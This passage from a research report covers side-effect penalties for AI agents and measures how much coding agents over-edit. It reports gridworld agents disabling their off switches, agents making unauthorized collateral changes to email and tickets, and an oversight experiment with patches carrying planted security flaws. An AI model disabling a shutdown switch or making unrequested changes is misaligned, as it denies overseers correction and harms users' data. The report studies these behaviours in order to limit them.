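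They give it a weak and a strong form. Suppose Anne and Bob each edit one of two linked artifacts. Under the weak form, if the artifacts agree and Anne then makes a small change, restoring consistency should make only a small change to Bob's. This gives no guarantee if Bob has been editing in the meantime. The strong form covers that case. Bob's artifact may already be so inconsistent with Anne's that restoring consistency has to change it a lot, but whether or not Anne makes her last small edit should make little difference to what Bob receives.

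One of their mathematical examples shows how this goes beyond least change. Anne's artifact holds a number, and the program must copy it to one of two branches in Bob's. Both branches are equally far from Bob's current version, so least change permits either. A program that always uses the same branch is predictable. The strong form rules out a program that uses one branch for negative numbers and the other for the rest, because changing Anne's number from −0.01 to 0.01 would change where Bob's data ended up.

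In mathematical terms, this requires continuity, meaning that nearby inputs should give nearby outputs. Cheney and colleagues particularly recommend Hölder continuity, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. They suggest requiring it only within regions where the program can behave well. That seems right, because some small edits ought to have large consequences. If Anne corrects one digit of a tax rate, every price in Bob's catalog may have to change, even if that surprises him.

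Least surprise still requires choosing a distance, because "small" has to be defined for each artifact. Cheney and colleagues think it is less sensitive to that choice than the strict rule is. More broadly, they conclude that a definition of consistency between two artifacts can't determine the best way to restore it, so the people who write the program have to specify that too.

### What a measure can decide

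People can use a measure to rank two edits once they agree on what both must achieve and what makes an edit a burden. The right measure depends on that burden. Changed line endings have no excess distance, but they can cause trouble for colleagues whose tools compare files line by line. A renamed variable adds no cognitive complexity, but a reviewer has to read every line that contains it. Necessity precision is more informative than either kind of distance for finding unneeded changes in a finished patch, provided that the tests are good and the patch isn't one solid block.

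An agent cannot learn from any measure of a change's size whether the press officer has sent the invitations, or whether a developer wanted the guard that no test requires. When two repairs are equally small, or the smallest one works only because it sidesteps the rule, the agent needs information from outside the diff.

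## How do impact measures from reinforcement learning bear on file edits?

Changing one character in a settings file can expose a company's customer records. Reinforcement learning researchers designed impact measures to score consequences like this, but for robots and simple games rather than documents.

### Rewards that leave things out

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number computed from a formula that its designers wrote. The formula usually covers only the goal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to carry a box across a room. If the formula leaves out vases, the agent loses nothing by breaking one on the way. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but then they would need one for every other object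 that somebody might care about. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded only for passing tests loses nothing by rewriting the rest of the file.

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a general penalty for changing the surroundings:

```
total reward = r(s, a) - β × d(s_now; s_base)
```

- s is the state, a full description of the surroundings at one moment, and a is the action the agent takes in it.
- r(s, a) is the reward for the task itself.
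- s_now is the state after the action.
- s_base is the baseline, the state with which the formula compares s_now.
- d is the deviation, a score for how far s_now departs from the baseline.
- β is the penalty weight, which sets how much the deviation counts against the task.

The weight β allows the agent to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out both. If each has a deviation of 1 and β is 10, the agent loses 10 points for either. Walking through the vase saves a few seconds, worth perhaps 1 point, so the agent goes around it. The omelette is worth 50 points, so the agent breaks the eggs.

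### Three baselines for a shared plan

The choice of baseline matters a lot when other people are working in the same place. The museum's plan shows why, even if deviation is crudely measured as the number of lines that differ between two versions of the file. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for correcting the launch date, and β is 0.1. While the agent works, the press officer adds 40 lines of contacts.

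With a starting-state baseline, the formula compares the plan with the version that the agent first opened. Once the agent has corrected the date, 41 lines differ, and the agent's total is 10 − 4.1 = 5.9. If it also deletes the contacts that the press officer added, only one line differs and its total is 9.9, so it gains four points by undoing a colleague's work.

Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference* and built a small test for it. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. With a starting-state baseline and either of the two main deviation measures in their study, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change. These measures concern which states the agent can still bring about, or how well it can still pursue other goals, so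 they might not penalize text that the agent can easily delete. But the press officer can't unsend an invitation, and an agent with this baseline could avoid a penalty by stopping her from sending it.

An inaction baseline removes that incentive. It compares the plan with the version that would exist if the agent had never started, and both versions contain the press officer's 40 lines. But the agent earns its 10 points once, when it corrects the date, and then loses 0.1 at every later step while the plan differs from the untouched version. It can stop the losses by changing the date back to 3 March, which is called *offsetting*. The starting-state baseline has the same flaw here, because the plan said 3 March at the start. In the original test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward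 and then put the vase back on the belt.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent this. It compares the plan with what it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent receives a single penalty of 0.1 for correcting the date and none for leaving the correction in place. Changing the date back would be a new action and would be penalized again. The press officer's lines never add to the agent's penalty, just as they wouldn't appear in a diff of the agent's own edits.

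This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent edits a schedule so that a nightly job deletes old records, only one line differs right after the edit. By the next morning the records are gone, but they would be gone even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the comparison shows no loss. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare a forecast of what follows the agent's action with a forecast of what follows inaction, assuming in both that the agent does nothing further. For a shared file, this requires predicting what other programs and people will do with it.

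Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring impact. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Much the same problem arises for an agent halfway through renaming a function in 30 files. Stopping there would take the website down, so the agent would get no penalty for taking it down in some other way.

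### Relative reachability

Counting changed lines is a weak measure of deviation, since it treats a typo and a deleted safety warning alike. An obvious alternative is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But any irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead ask how many possible states the agent can no longer reach:

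```
d(s_now; s_base) = (1 / |S|) × sum over all s of max(R(s_base; s) - R(s_now; s), 0)

R(x; y) = the highest achievable expected value of γ^N
```

Here S is the set of all possible states and |S| is their number. R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x, and N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. The discount γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, reachability depends only on whether the agent can get from x to y. If γ is slightly lower, slow routes count for less. Because of the "max", the agent is penalized for states that become harder to reach and gets no reward for states that become easier to reach.

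For example, a folder of three files, each either intact or permanently deleted, has eight possible states. With all three files intact, the agent can reach all eight. If γ is 1, deleting one file gives a deviation of 4/8, or 0.5, because the agent can no longer reach the four states in which that file exists. Deleting two files puts six states out of reach (0.75), and deleting all three puts seven (0.875). The simpler measure, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would give 1 in all three cases.

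### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues ask about goals rather than states. Their penalty compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals after an action with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing:

```
PENALTY(s, a) = |Q_1(s, a) - Q_1(s, ∅)| + ... + |Q_n(s, a) - Q_n(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Q_1(s, ∅) + ... + Q_n(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) - λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)
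```

R(s, a) is the reward for the assigned task. The n other goals are *auxiliary* goals, which nobody has asked the agent to pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Dividing by SCALE stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Like β, λ is the penalty weight. The method is called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP).

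The auxiliary goals can be random. Spilled paint gets in the way of nearly every plan for a factory floor, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will tend to avoid spilling it. In one test, five random goals were enough.

Turner and colleagues call the resulting behavior *conservative agency*, meaning that the agent pursues its assigned goal while staying able to pursue others. They expect designers to get the reward wrong at first and correct it after seeing what the agent does. A correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment. People correct editing agents in the same way, by reading the result and explaining what they meant. A good first edit is easy to correct, as small edits usually are.

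AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that is about to be switched off can gain a great deal of ability by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

Early tests used gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. With the stepwise baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP avoided interference, offsetting and pushing a box irretrievably into a corner. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best β for each room using a performance score that the agent never saw. A designer who had such a score for a real task could use it as the reward. In a separate set of five rooms, the version of AUP that learned without a model of its surroundings failed one test by disabling its off switch, because a one-step comparison with inaction missed most of the delayed effect. Turner (2022) reports in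 *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that AUP also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules.

### One character against 400 lines

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term *harmful success* for cases where a coding agent finishes an ordinary task and causes unintended harm on the way, for instance by weakening access controls. Imagine an agent that has to fix an export of customer records and also makes this change:

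```
- public = 0
+ public = 1
```

A second agent makes the same fix and leaves the setting alone, but reformats the 400 lines of the export program without changing what the program does. The diff for the reformatting is 400 times as large as the diff for the access change.

Three facts about the situation are enough to compare their impact: whether the program has the old or new layout, whether the records are private or public, and whether an outsider has read them. Together they give eight states. If γ is 1, every state is reachable from the start. Reformatting keeps them all reachable, because anyone can restore the old layout from the file's history, so its deviation is 0. If the records become public and an outsider downloads them within the hour, the four states in which no outsider has read them can't be reached again, even by setting the value back to 0. The deviation is then 4/8,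 or 0.5.

AUP ranks the two actions in the same order. Suppose the three auxiliary goals are to keep the records confidential, to have the program in its old layout, and to have it in its new layout. Each is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if not, ignoring the time it takes. Reformatting leaves all three at 1, so PENALTY is 0. The download reduces the first to 0, so PENALTY is 1. SCALE is 3.

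| Measure | Access setting | Reformatting |
|---|---|---|
| Lines deleted and inserted | 1 and 1 | 400 and 400 |
| States out of reach | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0 |
| AUP penalty before weighting | 0.33 | 0 |

The ranking also holds when γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and restoring the layout takes one step, reformatting scores at most 0.005, about a hundredth of the score for the access change.

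The result depends on what the state includes. If the state is just the text of the files, both edits are fully reversible and both score 0. The impact measure gives the right answer only because the state also records who has read the data. The comparison also has to cover the period after the edit, since nobody has downloaded anything at the moment the edit is made.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, reach a similar ranking with rules rather than a formula. They sort the actions of AI agents into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. An edit counts as restorable if the earlier state is on record, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Changes to access generally count as hard to recover, and deliberate disclosure to outsiders counts as irreversible because a backup can't undo it. The classes rest on judgment, and when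 one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the draft labels with AI help, he agreed with only 75. Where he disagreed, he usually chose a more severe class. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adds that better tools can remove the burden of undoing an action that has no exact inverse, but a better model or prompt can't. Version history is such a tool for text, but no similar tool exists for a file that a stranger has already copied.

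Diff size still reflects work for other people that the impact calculation leaves out. Somebody has to read the 400 reformatted lines to find the fix among them, and a colleague editing any of those lines may have to resolve conflicting changes.

Diff size also affects how easily an edit can be reversed once other people have built on it. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a later writer change it, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the later writer's work in all four of their test files. A three-way merge, which combines two edited versions by comparing each with their common ancestor, kept the later work when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. These were small artificial files, but the pattern should hold more widely. A reformatting that touches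 every line overlaps with almost any later edit, so it is easy to undo at first but may be tedious to undo after colleagues have changed the file.

Small diffs are therefore a reasonable default for ordinary text and code, but they give little protection against edits that change permissions, make payments or send messages. An agent needs a separate rule for those edits, however short they are.

### Objections and replies

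Turner and colleagues say that random auxiliary goals are enough. This is plausible on a grid, where a random goal is a preference among positions of the agent and the objects, so any damage will affect many such goals. For a document, a random goal would be a preference among strings of text, mostly gibberish, and hardly any such goals would relate to leaked records.

The goals also belong to the agent, so AUP protects the agent's options, which may differ from other people's, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. If an agent locks the museum's plan so that only it can make changes, it can still produce any text it likes, but the press officer can't. Designers could include her goals in the auxiliary set. Krakovna and colleagues suggest something similar for relative reachability, with weights for the states that people value most, perhaps learned from human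 feedback. Either remedy seems sensible, but designers would again have to find out what people care about, which a general penalty was supposed to make less necessary.

Nobody can compute these measures exactly for real files. Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is intractable beyond gridworlds. A single line of 40 characters, using only lowercase letters and spaces, already has about 10^57 possible versions. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that these measures need states the agent can observe, while advanced agents work in settings that nobody can observe completely. For example, an agent may not be able to tell whether someone has downloaded the customer records. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a sample of representative states, which helps with the number of states but not with those the agent can't observe.

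If the company asks the agent to publish the records, the AUP penalty is still 0.33. With a task reward of 1 and the default weight of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used, the agent nets 0.78 and publishes them. With a weight above 3, it would refuse. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals, and agents with a weight above 1 never finished the task. Designers can lower the weight until the agent becomes useful, but they need a single weight that allows the large changes people asked for and blocks the ones they didn't.

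Penalizing only losses would leave more room for improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty for negative effects alone. Such a penalty requires a way to tell which effects are negative, and it can again lead agents to disable the off switch. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with an inaction baseline disabled the switch when they were penalized only for losses, but left it alone when they were penalized for any difference from the baseline.

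The stepwise baseline never penalizes inaction, even when doing too little causes harm. Suppose the agent corrects the launch date but leaves the volunteers' arrival date a week early. It receives no penalty for their wasted morning, and if deviation is measured in changed lines, its penalty is smaller than that of an agent that fixed both dates. Defenders can answer that the task reward should account for the harm to the volunteers, and that the penalty is only a restraint. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes researchers as using the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. This is a fair reply, but it relies on the task reward to cover such harm, and the problem arose because task rewards leave things out.

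### Penalties on language-model agents

The gridworld studies involved no documents, so they apply to shared files only by analogy. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is closer to file editing because it tests an AUP-style penalty on a language model that repairs real software.

For each of 300 bug reports and feature requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In about half of the cases, the researchers arranged for the high-effort patch to contain a hidden security flaw. The low-effort patch was always clean and served as the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored every patch after seeing it alongside four files chosen at random from the project. A simple rule then picked the patch with the highest value of U − λΔ:

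```
Δ = |q_1(patch) - q_1(baseline)| + ... + |q_10(patch) - q_10(baseline)|

next λ = λ + η × (loss - α)
```

U is the patch's utility, which here depended only on how many turns the agent had to work on it. The reviewers' scores, q_1 to q_10, replace the Q-values in AUP, so nobody has to calculate how well the agent could pursue other goals. The loss is 1 if the chosen patch contained a planted flaw and 0 otherwise. α is the rate of flawed patches the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment.

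With the second formula, designers don't have to guess the right weight. If η is 0.3 and the target is 5%, a flawed patch raises λ by 0.285 and a clean one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen clean patches therefore offset one flawed patch, and the long-run rate of flawed patches settles at about one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches the target or falls below it if the baseline is harmless and the reviewers' scores always distinguish it from the alternatives.

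| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The penalty kept the rate of flaws close to the target, but at a 5% target the agent solved half as many tasks as it did with no penalty. The real loss is probably smaller, because a flawed patch counts as a solution if it passes the tests.

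Overman and Bayati acknowledge the method's limits. It needs feedback soon after each choice on whether the patch was flawed. The researchers had this feedback because they had planted the flaws, but a company would often find out much later or not at all. The method also controls an average rate, so it suits frequent small failures better than rare disasters. The objection about wanted changes applies here too, because the formula uses the absolute difference between scores, as AUP does. A patch that the reviewers rate three points better than the baseline gets the same penalty as one they rate three points worse.

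The experiment doesn't show that an impact penalty makes edits smaller, because Overman and Bayati measured flaws and solved tasks. In a simpler version, though, they gave five reviewers separate concerns, and two of these are very close to the norm of minimal edits. One reviewer looked for changes to unrelated files and functions, and another asked whether the fix needed each change. Someone could use the same setup to control over-editing by counting an unneeded change as the loss. (Training a model with a penalty on edit size is a different approach, since here the model itself never changes.)

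Other recent work on language-model agents also aims to limit side effects, but without a trained penalty. *POLAR* (2026) scores each action for reversibility before the agent takes it. The score can be as high as 1 if the action has an exact inverse, is lower if the agent can only partly make up for the action, and is 0 if the action has effects outside the system.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the request authorized, with small exceptions for bookkeeping, and counted every other change as collateral damage. If a user asks for a reply to a customer, for example, the agent may not also comment on the linked internal ticket. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included at least one unauthorized change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the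 goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where any change the agent made before asking a question counted as a violation. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

A list of permitted changes avoids some of the problems with impact measures. It needs no auxiliary goals or forecasts. A requested change adds no penalty, however large it is, and an unrequested change to an access setting counts even if it is one character long. But someone has to write the list for every task, and a stray comment counts as much as a leaked record unless someone also records how serious each one is. The study did not include coding agents. To include them, researchers would have to specify which files and paths each request covers, which is easy for a one-line fix and much harder for a request like "make the plan consistent".

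## How much do coding agents change beyond what was asked?

Two large studies reach different results partly because they use different baselines. Zhu and colleagues compared models' fixes to short functions with a known small repair, and found that leading models often change far more than the repair requires. Goel and colleagues compared agents in real codebases with developers, who also write more than the minimum. They found that agents submit much longer patches than developers do, but that the code in them is about as necessary as the developers' own.

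### Short functions with a known repair

Zhu and colleagues damaged 400 functions that average 10 executable lines, and none of the known repairs touches more than two lines. Each model received a function and its specification and wrote out a corrected version in a single reply. The researchers measured the size of an edit only if the repair passed the tests.

They tested 50 settings, counting some models both with and without extended reasoning. The average excess distance was 0.195. In a function of the median length, 102 tokens, with a one-token fault, a model would get about that score by making the repair and inserting 25 more tokens. The last column below converts other scores in the same way:

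| Model | Tasks solved | Excess distance | Equivalent extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 91.2% | 0.06 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.07 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.11 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.13 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.28 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.30 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.33 | 50 |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning | 71.3% | 0.44 | 81 |

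The function that GPT-5.4 expanded by 60 lines had only an off-by-one error. To test whether the function itself had prompted the rewrite, the researchers gave the same input to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, the median number of lines inserted per model ranged from two to 60. In this case, at least, the size of the edit depended mostly on the model.

The edits also vary widely around these averages. Five of the models made 10,000 attempts on a larger set of damaged functions, and 8,195 of the repairs passed. About a third of the passing repairs were no larger than the known repair. A quarter had an excess above 0.3, and 6% had an excess of at least 0.5.

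Large excess scores usually reflect over-editing. In the blind check of 100 high-scoring repairs, the annotator found 79 with unnecessary edits, 17 that were valid alternative fixes, and four that were unclear. Unnecessary edits therefore appeared in 82.3% of the 96 clear cases (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). The check relied on one person's judgment and did not cover repairs with low scores.

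The request may have encouraged some of the additions. It ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably read "complete" as a request to add missing checks. When the researchers also asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell but remained well above zero.

### When the instructions ask for minimal edits

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai et al., 2026) removes that ambiguity by telling every model to make minimal edits. Its main set contains 5,751 programs, each with one to four single-line faults. It scores each repair by precision, the share of changed lines that the fix needs. A repair that changes ten lines when only two were needed scores 20%. For each single-line fault, up to three lines can count as needed, so a slightly longer fix doesn't lower the score.

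None of the nine models had a precision above 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex solved almost the same share of tasks, 75.7% and 76.1%, but their precision was 71.8% and 39.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the best test results, solving 79.0% of tasks, but its precision was 45.0%.

These scores make the models look worse than they would on an ordinary sample, because the researchers started with 7,589 programs and removed the 1,838 that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly. The gaps between models are more informative than the absolute scores.

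A second set of 484 programs has faults that span several lines, and nearly half of them are files of 110 to 1,222 lines from real projects. Newer models did better on it, but the differences remained. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each reached 77.8% precision. GPT-5.5 reached 60.9%, though it solved more tasks than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% against 75.8%). Zhu's group also found that GPT-5.5 edits much more than Claude Opus 4.7, so that difference doesn't depend on one set of tasks or one way of counting.

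Chai and colleagues also tried agents on 500 of the programs with single-line faults. Claude Code, which could run the tests and read the error messages, had the highest precision of these agents, at about 50%. Feedback from tests helped models solve more tasks but didn't generally make their edits more precise. Agents therefore over-edit too, not just models that have to write a whole function in one reply.

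### Longer patches in real codebases

A fault in a real project can span several files, and nobody knows the smallest repair in advance, so researchers usually compare an agent's patch with the developer's. They can do this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects and that developers have already fixed.

Luo and colleagues compared successful patches from 28 systems on a benchmark leaderboard with the developers' patches. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed 2.2 times as many. The excess ranged from 18% for Agentless to 15,143% for a system built on the model GLM 4.6. The largest figure comes largely from extra files, because 320 of that system's 341 successful patches included edits to tests or scripts for reproducing the fault. But Trae, which solved the most problems in the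 sample, added no such edits and still changed nearly twice as many lines as the developers.

Goel and colleagues examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, mostly adding new features, across five programming languages. The researchers graded each patch by its necessity precision, the share of its pieces needed to pass the tests, and graded the developers' patches the same way.

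On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to the figure from the 28 systems. But this ratio includes the agents' tests and leaves out the developers' tests, which the benchmark stores separately. Most of the difference disappears when the count leaves out test files on both sides:

| Lines counted | Median model, relative to developers | Range across models |
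|---|---|---|
| All of the agent's changes | 2.33 | 0.94 to 5.10 |
| Changes outside test files | 1.09 | 0.79 to 2.03 |
| Code only | 0.86 | 0.72 to 1.36 |

The researchers call a piece of a patch an *extra edit* if the tests pass without it or if it changes a test file, since the benchmark doesn't grade test files. By number of pieces rather than lines, 61% of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation and 5% were comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, where patches have about six times as many pieces, 58% were code and 26% were tests. So the reassuring finding that most extra edits are tests holds for short repairs but not for larger features.

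Trae changed twice as many lines as developers despite adding no tests, while the median model in the later study changed fewer lines of code than developers did. The studies tested different systems and also calculated the ratio differently. Luo and colleagues average the ratios of individual patches, whereas Goel and colleagues divide the agent's total code lines by the developers' total. If a developer fixes one fault in 2 lines and another in 50, and an agent uses 8 and 40, the agent's patches are 4 times and 0.8 times as long, which averages 2.4. In total, though, the agent changed 48 lines to the developer's 52, a ratio of 0.92. Averaging the ratios makes an agent that pads small fixes look much worse, and the norm of minimal edits matters most for small fixes.

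### Agents and developers under three checks

Agents leave slightly less unneeded code than developers on average, judging by the benchmark's own tests. Their necessity precision averaged 0.887 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, three left significantly more, and four showed no clear difference. On DeepSWE, agents averaged 0.797 and developers 0.785, but no model was significantly better than the developers and two were significantly worse.

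The agents' average score of 0.887 means that about 11% of the code in the average patch is surplus. Across all patches combined, about 26% of the agents' code and 33% of the developers' isn't needed to pass the tests. The agents' per-patch figure is lower because many patches have only one piece of code, which almost always scores 1. Among patches with at least two pieces, agents average about 0.75 and developers 0.73.

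The researchers repeated the comparison with the stronger oracle, which adds short programs called *probes* to the tests. With this oracle, the developers come out ahead, and the gap goes from +2.3 to −4.5 percentage points. A third, more lenient rule counts a piece as needed if removing it changes the probes' results in any way, and it puts agents slightly ahead again:

| A piece of code counts as needed if ... | Agents | Developers | Gap in points |
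|---|---|---|---|
| the tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| the tests fail without it, or removing it changes behavior that the developer's version shares | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| the tests fail without it, or removing it changes behavior at all | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The reversal occurs because the stronger oracle is biased toward developers' changes. It checked pieces that don't affect the test results and reclassified 84% of the developers' as needed, but only 35% of the agents'. For example, the type guard in `parse_date` counts as needed if the developer wrote it, but as unneeded if only the agent did.

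The lenient rule has a different weakness, because it credits any behavior, even behavior nobody wanted. Whether agents or developers leave more unneeded code depends on whether the reader treats the developer's choices as the standard, so these results don't settle which group leaves more.

Of the 3,559 unneeded pieces of agents' code that the researchers probed, 89% changed the program's behavior, for example by raising an error on an unusual input. The developer's version behaved like the patch *without* the piece in 1,586 cases, about one in ten of all the pieces of code the agents wrote. Those are the clearest cases of unrequested behavior, though a maintainer might welcome some of them. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the 18 models in the study, wrote the probes. On a sample of 388 pieces, a second model's probes found a change in 81%, compared with 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol's, so the true share may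 be somewhat lower.

No person has judged whether these pieces were necessary. Goel and colleagues prepared 80 for people to label but left the labeling for later work. Instead, they checked whether the agents' code was in functions that the developer had also changed. About 18% of all pieces were outside those functions, compared with 43% of the pieces that weren't needed to pass the tests. The tests therefore help identify code that a developer probably wouldn't have written, but more than half of the pieces they flag are in functions that the developer changed too.

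The developers' patches are also a weak standard for minimality in larger work. On SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark, only about half of the code in the developers' patches was needed to pass the tests, on average. Two models scored about 11 points higher than the developers, mainly because the developers had written code beyond what the tests check.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The answer depends most on whether an agent's changes are compared with the smallest possible repair or with what developers write. A model that inserts 44 unneeded tokens into a ten-line function has clearly exceeded the smallest repair. An agent that leaves a quarter of its code unneeded has exceeded it too, but has done no worse than a developer who leaves a third.

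The measures also score rewrites differently. Replacing a whole function gives a high excess distance, but it also gives a perfect necessity precision if the new code is one continuous block. The study of real codebases would therefore miss some of the over-editing in short functions.

The models also worked under different conditions. In the short-function study, a model had to reproduce every line it wanted to keep, so leaving code alone took as much writing as changing it. The agents in the other study had editing tools that could replace a few lines in a file. These tools might make agents edit less, though Claude Code's low precision on short programs suggests that tools aren't enough to prevent unnecessary changes.

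No model appears in both studies. The newest models in the short-function study are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents in the other study mostly used later ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the difference in results could therefore be due to improvements in the models. Running the same models through both tests would show how much.

SWE-bench Verified may also understate how much agents change beyond what was asked. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that its problems may have been in the models' training data, and a model that has seen the developer's fix can more easily write a compact one.

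### Differences between models

AI developers have made uneven progress on reducing excess changes. In the short-function study, the excess for Anthropic's models fell from 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.7. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.31 for GPT-4.1 to about 0.40 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, then fell to 0.30 for GPT-5.5. Extended reasoning made edits smaller for some models and larger for others. Larger models didn't reliably make smaller edits either. In one family of open models, the excess was 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

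Models also differ in what they add. GPT-6 Astra edited test files in all 400 of its successful patches on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 45 of 367. That difference affects the number of changed lines but not the necessity of the code:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: solved | Necessity of code | DeepSWE: solved | Necessity of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
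| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.912 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 67.3% | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 41.6% | 0.814 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 21.2% | 0.798 |
| Developers | – | 0.864 | – | 0.785 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solve almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini leaves 1.23 unneeded pieces of code per task, compared with 0.34 for Claude. The three Gemini Flash models in the study were the only ones significantly below the developers, and they were still significantly below them when the researchers compared all 18 models on the same 99 tasks.

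The main results come from one harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. In smaller checks, switching to Claude Code changed the average necessity by at most 0.016 for three models on SWE-bench Verified, and switching to OpenAI's Codex CLI changed it by 0.006 for six GPT models on DeepSWE. The choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of harness, at least among these commercial products.

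Whether better models edit less depends on the tasks. Goel and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1, when two rankings are opposite, to 1, when they are the same. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between the share of tasks a model solved and the necessity of its code was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. On DeepSWE it was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The correlation was still −0.52 after the researchers adjusted for stronger models solving a different mix of tasks.

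As in DeepSWE, the higher-ranked leaderboard systems changed more lines. The top 12 changed an average of 223% more lines than developers, compared with 118% more for the bottom 12. On the short functions, however, the settings that solved more tasks tended to have less excess. All four settings that solved at least 90% of the tasks had an excess below 0.08, and every setting with an excess above 0.3 solved 77% or less.

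One possible explanation is that needlessly rewriting a nearly correct function mostly creates chances to break it, while extra code in a large feature sometimes covers a case that the tests check. The studies don't test this, and their data are poorly suited to testing it because they measure the size or necessity of edits mainly in successful attempts. If an agent solves the problem but breaks something else with an unrequested change, the attempt fails and drops out of the figures, so the most damaging over-edits are the most likely to be missing.

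## What happens to the rest of a document when a model edits part of it?

Recipes, ledgers and essays have no tests, so no check will fail if an agent changes 200 grams of butter to 800 while reorganizing a recipe. To measure this kind of damage, researchers need another way to tell whether an edit preserved a document's content.

### Editing a document and then reversing the edit

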